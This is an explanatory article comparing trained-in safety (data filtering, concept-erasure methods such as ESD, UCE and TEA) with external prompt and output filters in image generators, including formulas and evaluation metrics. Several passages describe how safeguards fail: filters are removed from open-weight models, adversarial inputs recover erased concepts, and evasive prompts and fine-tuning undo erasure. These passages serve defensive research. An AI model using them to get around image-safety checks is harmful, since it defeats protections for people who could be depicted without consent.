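# Trained-in safety and external filters in image generators: which should do what

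## Where safety measures sit in an image generator

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written request (the prompt), and sometimes an input picture, into a new image. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX and the generator inside ChatGPT. These networks learn from vast collections of captioned pictures, many of them scraped from the internet. Kim and Qi (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that these collections include explicit material, copyrighted styles and private images, all of which the finished models can reproduce.

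Developers can limit what an image generator produces in two broad ways. One is trained-in safety, which changes the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the network's output. The other is to leave the generator as it is and add separate programs that check prompts and finished images. It can be hard to tell which group a safeguard belongs to, but the answer largely determines who can switch it off.

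### From prompt to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Stable Diffusion, which safety researchers often use as a test case, has three main parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a set of numbers that represents its meaning. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by the embedding. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. When the noise is gone, an image decoder expands the latent into a full picture.

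Developers train the denoising network by adding a known amount of noise to compressed images and scoring how closely the network predicts that noise from the noisy compressed image and its caption. What the network can draw depends on its training images and captions, since the training process includes no rule about permitted subjects.

At each step of making an image, the software usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

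guided prediction = unprompted prediction + α × (prompted prediction − unprompted prediction)

The number α is the guidance scale. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives 7.5 as its typical value. The formula matters for safety because it is part of the code that runs the network, and anyone who can edit that code can add or delete terms.

Some newer generators, such as Z-Image, use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and flow-matching models as the same loop, which starts from noise and applies a learned update until an image appears. Safeguards can therefore act at much the same places in both.

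Generators that form part of a chat model differ more. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the earlier DALL·E series used diffusion, while GPT-4o's image generation is autoregressive, meaning that it builds the image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, much as a language model writes text. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) groups such systems by how closely they integrate language and image generation. Some turn images into tokens and use one transformer (the network design behind most language models) to predict both text and image tokens. Others also use a single transformer but produce the image by diffusion. In the least integrated systems, such as Qwen-Image, a vision-language model reads the prompt and passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion network.

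The main change for users is that the earlier conversation and any uploaded pictures affect the image, as OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes. The change also matters for safety, because a language model can process the user's request before the image-making step, and developers can train that model to decline.

### Two requests on their way through

Suppose one user asks for a sexually explicit photograph of a named actress, and another asks for a labeled drawing of the female reproductive organs for a nursing textbook. A sensible policy forbids the photograph and allows the drawing, but the prompts share some vocabulary and the pictures share some anatomy. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of four generators on visceral, cadaveric and genital anatomy, in which the platforms' content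 restrictions affected some of the prompts.

**Training data.** The earliest safety measure is to run a detector over the training pictures and discard the explicit ones. A generator trained on very few such pictures should produce the photograph badly. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has this kind of safety, according to Qi and colleagues. Detectors miss some explicit pictures, though, as *AEGIS* (2026) notes, and filtering again means retraining the generator. According to *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on A100 chips. If the detector also discarded medical plates, the textbook drawing would be worse too, and its author would get no error message explaining why.

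After training, the developer can still adjust the network's weights, either through safety fine-tuning, which makes it prefer safe outputs or refuse harmful requests, or through concept erasure, which stops it from depicting a chosen concept such as nudity. A request for a prohibited image then runs through every step as usual but produces a different image. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that pictures from PixArt-alpha, an open model, often failed to match the explicitness of the prompt, and they infer that its developers had built the limit into the weights. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, points out that such changes can also affect related harmless concepts. Erasing nudity, for example, could easily affect anatomical drawings.

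**The chat model's decision.** A chat model that handles the conversation can decline to start image generation. OpenAI calls this "a first line of defense." The chat model has the whole conversation as input, so an earlier message about a nursing textbook can count in favor of generating a requested drawing.

The **prompt filter** is a separate program that checks the request before the generator runs. It may be a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier. A crude list that includes the names of sexual organs would block the textbook author's request, but might let the other request through if the user didn't use those words.

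**Guidance during sampling.** The operator can also add a safety term to the guidance formula, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, steers each denoising step toward the prompt and away from a set of unsafe concepts.

The last safety measure is the **output filter**, a program that checks the finished image. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, for example, replaces a flagged image with a black one. An output filter can catch a harmful image even when the prompt looked innocent. But it runs only after the generator has finished, and *InGuard* counts the computing time for every blocked image as waste.

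A service can combine these measures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for instance, lists training-data filtering and checks on the request, uploaded pictures and the final image.

### Can the safeguard come off without touching the weights?

These measures differ in whether someone can remove or replace them without changing the generator's weights. This is possible for prompt filters and output filters, since the generator runs just as well without them. It is not possible for data filtering, fine-tuning or erasure, because their effects exist only as values of the weights.

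| Safeguard | When it acts | Separable from the generator's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Before training | No |
| Safety fine-tuning, concept erasure | After the main training | No |
| Chat model's refusal | Before the generator runs | Yes, if the generator is a separate network; less cleanly if the two share weights |
| Prompt filter | Before the generator runs | Yes |
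| Safety guidance | During denoising | Yes |
| Checks on embeddings or half-finished latents | During encoding and denoising | Yes |
| Output filter | After decoding | Yes |

Research papers draw the line between trained-in safety and external filters inconsistently, especially for guidance. Zheng and colleagues count guidance as a safeguard outside the released weights, but Qi and colleagues list Safe Latent Diffusion, a guidance method, under "internal defenses" with methods that rewrite the weights, as do Zhang and colleagues. Kim and Qi even list GuardT2I, a program that screens prompts, among concept erasure methods, while Qi and colleagues call it an external filter. The meaning of a claim that internal defenses beat filters therefore depends on which methods are counted as internal. By the test of separability, guidance belongs with the filters because, although it acts in the middle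 of generation, a user with the code can delete it and get the original model back.

*InGuard* is also an external safeguard, although it runs inside the generation pipeline. It uses the generator's own text embeddings to grade each prompt as unsafe, risky or benign, adjusts the embeddings of risky prompts, and inspects the latent partway through denoising. That last check saves 50 to 55.6% of the denoising steps on the requests it stops. None of this changes the generator's weights, so anyone who runs the generator without the add-ons has an unguarded model.

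A chat model's refusals are hard to classify for a different reason. They come from training, like any fine-tuned behavior, but they sit in the part that handles language and control whether the image-making part receives the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a variation, a "thinking" mode trained to turn a harmful request into a safe one before making the picture. If the generator is a separate network, someone who obtained only that network would get none of this protection. The separation is less clean when one transformer does both jobs, though even for GPT-4o OpenAI reported how its filters performed with and without the chat model's refusals. It seems fairest to call such refusals trained in, but upstream of the generator.

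### Hosted services and open weights

Who can remove a safeguard depends on who runs the generator. A hosted service runs it on the provider's computers. Users send prompts and receive pictures but have no access to the code, so they cannot remove the filters, account rules and monitoring that the provider puts around the generator (the wrapper). With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them on their own machine and modify them. Zheng and colleagues base their threat model on this difference, since a person who runs a released model privately can leave out the filters and the guidance. Trained-in safety is part of the downloaded model, but retraining can in principle bring erased concepts back, so the researchers exclude anyone who retrains the model from their threat model.

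The two settings also divide control differently. The developer trains the generator and the deployer offers it to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, whereas a small company that puts Stable Diffusion behind a website is only a deployer and has to decide what wrapper to add. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to make similar decisions when they tested five systems in *OVERT*. For FLUX1.1-Pro, they chose a setting on the model's built-in safety scale. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has open weights, they switched on an external image checker.

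People use open models heavily to make sexual material. Zheng and colleagues cite a count of 40.6 million images from Civitai, a site where people share open models and the images they make with them. The share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of that may be lawful adult content, so the figure is better evidence of demand for unrestricted generators than of harm.

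### What researchers measure

**Risk ratio** is the share of harmful test prompts that still yield a harmful image, so lower is safer. Zhang and colleagues make two images for each prompt and count the prompt if their detector flags either one. On requests for explicit pornography, Stable Diffusion 1.4 with no added defense scored 0.976. The two-image rule raises scores. A generator that produced a harmful image on 30% of independent attempts would have a risk ratio of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Their detector is also right only 91.8% of the time, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence of a real difference.

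The choice of prompts can matter more than either of these. *InGuard* reports that the share of Z-Image-Turbo's images flagged as pornographic ranged from 11% to 64% across six prompt collections. Zhang and colleagues discarded prompts that failed to produce the intended harmful content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which probably makes those two models look somewhat worse than they otherwise would. Risk ratios are useful for comparing safeguards within one study, but comparing numbers from different papers is mostly a mistake.

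**Over-refusal** means blocking or refusing a request that the policy allows. The usual measure is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that look risky. Cheng and colleagues counted error messages, written refusals and blacked-out pictures as refusals. In their tests, DALL·E 3 refused 7.5% of harmless prompts that touched on individual privacy through its programming interface and 88% through a ChatGPT-based website. The image-making network was presumably the same in both cases, so the difference most likely comes from the chat model or other parts of the system around the generator.

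A refusal rate misses some failures on harmless requests. If concept erasure has damaged a generator's ability to draw anatomy, the textbook author still gets a picture, but a bad one, and the refusal rate stays at zero. Researchers therefore also use two measures of quality.

**FID**, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two sets of images, for example those from a generator before and after a safety change. An image-recognition network converts every picture into a list of features. Researchers then take the average μ and the covariance Σ of the features in each set and compute

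FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of zero means that the two sets have the same averages and the same spread, so lower is better.

**CLIP score** measures how well an image matches its prompt. The CLIP network places images and text in a shared space, and the score rises as the two get closer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 30.97 before any defense and 25.08 after MACE, an erasure method, had removed several categories of harmful content at once.

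Realism and adherence to the prompt are both coarse measures. A drawing can look realistic and fit its prompt while showing the organs in the wrong place, and Wang and colleagues warn that neither measure captures anatomical correctness.

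## The case for building safety into the generator

The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but users could switch it off and generate anything the model was able to produce. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, took this as a reason to change the weights instead. They argued that the weights are safe to distribute once a developer has removed a concept from them, because every copy of the model has the same limit and there is no separate filter to delete.

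Researchers still argue for building safety into the generator. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes filters and data cleaning as "surface-level patches rather than structural solutions." *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that filters don't address the root cause of unsafe pictures. It adds that retraining is done once, while some safeguards that act during generation add work to every request.

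Trained-in safety can also give the user something better than a refusal. In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) aim to build a generator that leaves out the unsafe part of a request and draws the rest. A novelist who asks for a battlefield with more gore than the policy allows would get a battlefield without the gore, whereas an output filter might return a black square.

All of this depends on how generators store concepts. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples. Erasure targets an idea, such as nudity, that the model may have learned from millions of pictures. It can only work cleanly if the network stores that idea at least partly separately from related ones, such as anatomy.

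### Leaving pictures out of the training data

The most direct way to keep an ability out of a generator is never to train it on images that teach it. OpenAI tried this with its 2022 image generator, DALL·E 2, and describes the procedure in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Staff specified the violent and sexual images they wanted to exclude, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, and trained classifiers on them. To reduce a classifier's false alarms, they had people label images it had flagged. To find what it missed, they trained hundreds of versions of it on different portions of the labeled data, noted which violating images it tended to get wrong, and had people label similar images from the unlabeled collection. They then ran the finished classifiers over the whole collection of hundreds of millions of images.

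The developers set the filters' threshold to discard too much rather than too little, because a developer can always train a model on something new later, but removing what it has learned is much harder. The filters removed roughly 5% of the collection, and most of those images broke no rule.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. The filtered version made less explicit content, as expected, but it also showed a stronger gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo," the unfiltered version produced more men than women, while the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filters had discarded more pictures of women, perhaps because the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often, and perhaps because the classifiers themselves were biased. The captions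 supported this explanation, since filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent.

OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had cut most heavily. Its illustration is a collection that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Two-thirds of what remains is cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance. For real data, where nobody has a list of the affected categories, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, and set

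weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the cats-and-dogs case, an ideal classifier would give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection and a cat picture about 43%. The resulting weights are 1.5 and 0.75, the same two-to-one ratio. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would respond to broad categories and not simply relearn the filter. Applying the weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1%.

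For the next model, OpenAI made its filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against images of women.

Retraining a model on filtered data whenever a new problem turns up is expensive, and the retrained model can still produce much of the unwanted content. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through two versions of Stable Diffusion, the original produced 796 images with exposed body parts and the version trained on filtered data produced 417. These two problems led researchers to look for ways to change a model after it has been trained.

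### Turning a generator's knowledge against itself

The method that Gandikota and colleagues proposed, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, needs no pictures at all. It needs only the name of the concept. Its starting point is a wish about probabilities:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here x is a picture, c is the concept and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. P_old(c | x) is how strongly the original model associates the picture with the concept. If two pictures were equally likely before the erasure, and their associations with the concept were 0.9 and 0.1, then η = 1 makes the second nine times as likely as the first.

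A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. Bayes' rule turns the formula above into a target for the noise prediction:

ε_new(x_t, c, t) ← ε_old(x_t, t) − η [ε_old(x_t, c, t) − ε_old(x_t, t)]

The terms are these:

- x_t is a half-finished picture at step t.
- ε_old(x_t, t) is the noise that the original model predicts with no prompt.
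- ε_old(x_t, c, t) is the noise it predicts when the prompt is the name of the concept.
- The difference in brackets is what the name adds to the prediction.
- ε_new(x_t, c, t) is what the edited model should learn to predict for that prompt.

These are the terms of the ordinary guidance formula with the sign reversed, so ESD subtracts what guidance would add. Gandikota and colleagues checked that the bracketed difference contains the concept by amplifying it tenfold and decoding it into a picture. They could see the concept's style and attributes in the result.

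Training uses two copies of the generator, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy produces a half-finished picture from the concept's name. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without it, and combining the two predictions gives the target. Training then adjusts the trainable copy's weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between that copy's prediction and the target. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times, with one picture each time. ESD remains a standard baseline, for instance in *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which deals with flow-matching models.

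The choice of which weights to change matters as much as the formula. Text enters the image network through its cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the picture. The ESD-x version changes only those layers, which suits removing an artist's style, since the style should disappear only when the prompt names the artist. For nudity, the researchers preferred ESD-u, which changes the other layers, because a generator can draw nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

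#### A worked example

Suppose a developer has erased "nudity" with η = 1, and a user asks for "a nude woman in a garden." The noise prediction contains thousands of numbers, and the table shows invented values for one of them. For that number, the unprompted prediction is 0.20, the idea of nudity adds 0.30, and the woman and the garden together add 0.10. The last column applies the usual guidance scale of 7.5.

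| Model | No prompt | "Nudity" | "A nude woman in a garden" | The same prompt after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3.20 |
| Edited | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −1.30 |

For the prompt "nudity," the training target is 0.20 − (0.50 − 0.20), or −0.10. If the training carries over to the longer prompt, the contribution of nudity changes from +0.30 to −0.30 there as well. Guidance multiplies every contribution by 7.5. The woman and the garden add 0.75 in both rows, but nudity adds 2.25 in the first row and subtracts 2.25 in the second. Guidance, which normally makes a picture follow its prompt, then pushes the picture away from the erased part of the prompt.

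Real contributions don't add up this neatly, and ESD trains only on the short prompt, so the effect may not fully transfer to other prompts. The example also shows how damage spreads to related concepts, since the difference that ESD subtracts includes whatever "nudity" has in common with "woman" or with a labeled anatomical drawing. A larger η subtracts more of these shared features along with the rest. *Obliviate* (2026), which applies negative guidance to autoregressive generators, also found that raising η generally strengthened the erasure but at some point reduced image quality.

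### Editing attention weights in one calculation

ESD finds its new weights through gradual training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that calculates new weights directly, in less than a minute. UCE changes two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a word's embedding into a "key" and the other turns it into a "value." According to Wei and colleagues, the key guides where in the picture a concept should appear, and the value determines what appears there.

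UCE starts with two lists. E holds the embeddings of concepts to change, and P holds the embeddings of concepts to preserve. For each matrix, the method looks for new weights W that minimize

Σ over E of ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the new matrix maps each unwanted concept cᵢ to a chosen replacement vᵢ*. The second is small when the new matrix gives nearly the same output as the old one for each preserved concept cⱼ. Each replacement is the old matrix's output for some other text. An artist's name, for example, might map to the output for "art." For nudity, the researchers used the output for an empty prompt, so that including the word has roughly the same effect as leaving it out.

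This is the same kind of problem as fitting a line through points, only with more dimensions, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The second bracket has to be invertible, and it may not be if the two lists cover too few directions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version with a third term in the objective that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

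To keep medical illustration working, a developer could put phrases such as "anatomical drawing" in the preserve list. How much this helps depends on the embeddings. A matrix maps similar inputs to similar outputs, so if the embedding for a forbidden phrase is close to that for a permitted one, any edit that greatly changes the output for the first will also change the output for the second. Reducing one of the two sums then increases the other, and the solution is a compromise.

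Wei and colleagues regard that compromise as the method's basic flaw and replace the second sum with a stricter rule. They restrict the edit to directions in which the preserved embeddings have almost no content, so preserved concepts stay nearly unchanged. But if a harmful concept has little content outside the preserved directions, the edit can't change it much. Wei and colleagues also report some loss of image quality.

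### Learning from pairs of safe and unsafe pictures

ESD steers the generator away from a concept, and UCE replaces the concept with a neutral one. AlignGuard, which Liu and colleagues first called SafetyDPO, instead trains the generator on examples of what it should have drawn. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers use to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers.

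To make the pairs, a language model lists unsafe concepts, writes a prompt around each one, and then rewrites the prompt to remove the unsafe element while changing as little else as possible. The generator itself then draws a picture from each prompt. The safe and unsafe versions ideally differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe. Nobody has to label images by hand. The full collection covers 723 concepts.

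For a prompt p, a preferred picture x⁺ and a rejected picture x⁻, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ( −β [ (L(x⁺) − L_ref(x⁺)) − (L(x⁻) − L_ref(x⁻)) ] )

L(x) is the error that the model in training makes when it predicts the noise added to picture x, given the prompt. A model with a low error on a picture is more likely to generate pictures like it. L_ref(x) is the same error for a frozen copy of the original model. The first difference therefore shows whether training has made the model more or less likely to generate pictures like the preferred one, and the second shows the same for the rejected one. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the differences. At the start the two models are identical, so both differences are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model's error decreases on the safe picture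 and increases on the unsafe one.

Liu and colleagues apply this loss twice and add the results. The first term uses the unsafe prompt, with the safe picture as the preferred answer. On its own, this would reward the model for ignoring what people ask for. The second term therefore uses the safe prompt with the same two pictures, so that drawing the safe picture also follows the prompt.

Performance dropped when a single training run covered hundreds of concepts. The researchers guessed that the task requires too much understanding of context, since a knife belongs in a picture of a kitchen but is unsafe in a picture of someone using it to harass another person. They trained a separate small add-on to the weights for each category, such as violence or sexual content, then combined them. For each neuron, the merged version keeps the weights from the add-on that most often had the strongest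 response across a sample of unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues say that folding the result into the generator's own weights makes it difficult to reverse, and they recommend doing this for public releases.

### What the 2026 methods change

Most early erasure methods adjusted the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and many depended on details of its design. Newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use a different kind of network. TEA, the method of Farashah and colleagues, avoids this dependence by retraining only the text encoder.

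Its training data consist of 250 pairs of prompts written by a language model. One prompt in each pair contains the concept, and the other, called the anchor, keeps the rest of the scene. For example, "a topless woman in garden" is paired with "a woman in summer dress in garden." A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the encoder's output which kind of prompt went in, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. A separate penalty keeps the encoding of each anchor close to what the original encoder produced, since otherwise the encoder could succeed by giving every prompt the same useless encoding.

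The reasoning behind this is that the image network receives only the encoding. If nothing can distinguish the encodings of explicit prompts from those of safe ones, the image network can't treat them differently either. The researchers prove a bound:

risk on concept prompts ≤ risk on safe prompts + ½ d

Risk is the probability that the picture shows the concept, and d is twice the largest difference in how often any classifier in a given class flags the two groups of encodings. Suppose safe prompts yield nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 55% of the explicit encodings and 50% of the safe ones. Then d is 0.10 and the risk on explicit prompts is at most 6%. But the bound applies to an average over one distribution of prompts, so it may not hold for a very different kind of prompt.

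TEA applies the discriminator to every word in the prompt, not just the one that names the concept. A text encoder's representation of each word includes information from other words, so in a prompt containing "nude," the representations of "woman" and "garden" also carry information about nudity. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the explicit words, the share of deliberately evasive prompts that succeeded on one test rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and the encoders trained for that model lowered the success rate of evasive prompts on FLUX.1-dev without further training.

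OPSD-Erase, from Zheng and colleagues, does change the image generator itself, and it addresses a different weakness. Once an edit alters the first few steps of generation, the partly generated images that follow may be unlike any the editing procedure covered, so the edited model has to work in conditions it wasn't trained for.

OPSD-Erase therefore lets the model under training run all the way from noise on a prompt with the unwanted concept, and collects the half-finished pictures it passes through. At each of them, training reduces

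½ ‖μ_new(x_t, c₁) − μ_old(x_t, c₂)‖²

where μ is the result of one step of generation, c₁ is the prompt with the unwanted concept and c₂ is the same prompt with a safe subject in its place. A frozen copy of the original supplies μ_old. Other prompts, which have nothing to do with the concept, go into the same training batches with the original model's own behavior as the target. Because the formula concerns the result of a step and not the noise prediction, the researchers could use it on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Z-Image.

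Zheng and colleagues also measured how far four edited models strayed from the safe target at each step. One older method had trained on a fixed set of pictures from the original model, and its error grew as its half-finished pictures moved away from the original's. UCE and another method had a persistent error, while OPSD-Erase stayed close to the target. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it. They left out ESD, which already took its half-finished pictures from the model it was editing. The gain could come partly from the explicit safe target or from the unrelated prompts.

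### Suppressed or removed?

A generator that no longer draws nudity on request may have lost the ability to draw it, or only the connection between the word and the image. Its ordinary output doesn't show which. Diffusion models tend to produce a coherent picture even from a string of random letters, so a coherent picture of something else is weak evidence that the ability is gone. *VisualErase* (2026) observes that many methods work by redirecting the generator when the text relates to the concept, which means that they break only the connection.

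*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edited model responds to the prompt by generating something else, but may still retain knowledge of the concept. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept under any circumstances. The team, which included two of ESD's developers, used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles, then looked for traces of them in the edited models.

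With plain prompts, every method seemed to work, since a classifier recognized the erased concept in fewer than 5% of the pictures. When the researchers searched for inputs that might bring it back, the rate rose to 71% for UCE, 66% for ESD-x and 32% for ESD-u. Methods closer to removal kept the rate at 6% or less but did more harm to unrelated concepts. Some methods that did well on one test failed another. None of the concepts was nudity, so the percentages may not apply to safety uses, but they contradict the 2023 claim that nobody could get around ESD even with access to the weights.

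Supporters of trained-in safety have answered by making the search for such inputs part of the training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, call their method AdvUnlearn. It alternates between two problems:

1. With the weights fixed, find the variation on the prompt, c*, that best brings the erased concept back.
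2. With c* fixed, change the weights to erase the concept for that prompt too.

The second step uses the ESD loss. Applied directly, this made the generator harder to fool but visibly damaged ordinary pictures. The researchers therefore added a penalty:

total loss = ESD loss for c* + γ × average of ‖ε_new(x_t | c̃) − ε_old(x_t | c̃)‖²

Here c̃ stands for prompts from a separate collection that the edit should leave unchanged, and γ is the weight given to preserving them. In experiments, the method worked better on the text encoder than on the image network, and other generators could use the same hardened encoder.

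This is a good reply to the worry about cleverly worded prompts, but a weaker one to the original objection, because editing only the text encoder leaves the image network unchanged. By Lu and colleagues' distinction, AdvUnlearn and TEA look more like very thorough avoidance than removal. That may be all a developer needs if users can only type prompts, since an ability that no prompt can trigger is as good as missing. It is less reassuring for open weights, which users can also train further. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that developers of existing methods have paid limited attention to whether erasure lasts through later fine-tuning, and Farashah and colleagues leave the question open for TEA.

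## The case for separate filters

The harm in a picture often depends on facts the picture doesn't show. An explicit photorealistic image may be lawful adult material if the woman in it is imaginary, and serious abuse if she is a real actress who never agreed to it. The generator can't distinguish these cases, and more training wouldn't change that. Supporters of separate filters conclude that safety measures should cover the whole service, not just the generator.

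McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. By contrast, work on the most advanced AI models typically deals with what a model can do regardless of the application.

### From phishing emails to intimate pictures

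Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defenses against misuse should mostly lie outside the model. Most of their examples, including phishing, involve language models. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The email itself contains nothing malicious, and the model never receives the harmful web page behind the link. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including marketing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer who relies on the model alone will miss harmful uses and also block innocent ones.

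Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to images in a footnote. Their essay first listed intimate images made without consent as an exception, because it considered them harmful regardless of context. A reader objected, and they came to agree that these images illustrate the rule. A request doesn't show whether the person depicted consented, so a model can refuse all the nonconsensual images only by refusing all intimate images. They think this blanket ban is worth its drawbacks, unlike a ban on emails, and that developers can try to enforce it in the model itself, at least when the weights are closed. They still consider sexual images of children an exception, since these are harmful however they are used.

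The argument for separate filters is stronger for some pictures than for others. It gives no reason to leave out trained-in limits on sexual images of children. For nudity, it shows that a built-in limit also hinders people with legitimate needs, such as the person writing the nursing textbook. It is strongest for pictures like a realistic image of a politician in handcuffs, which could be satire, a still for a film or disinformation.

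This argument does not directly support placing a filter next to the generator, though, because such a filter has no information about consent either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defenses further downstream, where people use the output. For phishing, they name email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. The equivalent for pictures would be checks by the sites where people post them.

A hosted service has more information to work with than the generator alone. Its provider can monitor requests and identify misuse afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. One request to change the clothes in a photograph might come from a fashion shop, but two hundred, each with a photograph of a different woman, would be hard to explain innocently. In 2024, however,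 they found no reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of this in their exceptions. The remaining dispute is over how many kinds of harmful picture resemble the phishing email.

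### What remains after removal

Even where context doesn't matter, taking something out of a generator's training data may not keep it out of the pictures. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make this point about generative AI in general in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The paper covers American copyright law, privacy and safety, and its safety examples are mostly about dangerous chemistry and biology.

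People often confuse two goals, removal and suppression. Removal means that certain training data have no influence on the model, which in practice usually requires training a new model without them. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, either by modifying the model or by adding something around it. Filtering the training data is an attempt at removal, while concept erasure and output filters are both suppression.

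Removing images from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce similar ones, because generative models generalize beyond the examples they learned from. If a developer removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman, the model could still learn the character from any remaining photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. The developer could also remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human form, but the model would then lose the ability to generate many other things.

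Bogen and colleagues also give the real example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's own photographs, such as ones from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse," the generator can still produce pictures that resemble him.

The same reasoning applies to the explicit photograph of the actress. Deleting every explicit photograph of her from the training data would achieve little if the data still held ordinary pictures of her and explicit pictures of other people, since generators are good at combining the two. Deleting all explicit pictures would do more, but the test by Gandikota and colleagues showed that a generator trained on filtered data can still produce nudity. A user's prompt can also reintroduce information that a developer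 has removed, as Bogen and colleagues note, and an uploaded photograph presumably can too.

If the aim is to keep certain pictures from reaching anyone, checking the pictures is more direct than trying to control everything a generator could make them from. Bogen and colleagues suggest that people who ask for unlearning often want output suppression instead. But they expect all suppression to be imperfect, and no filter can control what someone later does with a harmless-looking output.

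Filters also need the knowledge that the developer wanted to get rid of, since a filter for Spider-Man has to recognize him. Facebook ran into this problem when it tried to stop intimate images from spreading without consent. It asked users to upload the images so that it could identify them. But a classifier that recognizes something can't draw it, so the knowledge does less harm in the classifier than in the generator.

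### Checking the prompt

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked a prompt, but it misses paraphrases. A text classifier, trained on labeled examples, instead scores the whole prompt, and the service blocks prompts that score above a threshold.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, combine a word list with two checks that compare meanings. Their system, VALOR, turns the prompt into an embedding and measures how close it is to the embeddings of known unsafe phrases. The measure is cosine similarity:

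cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

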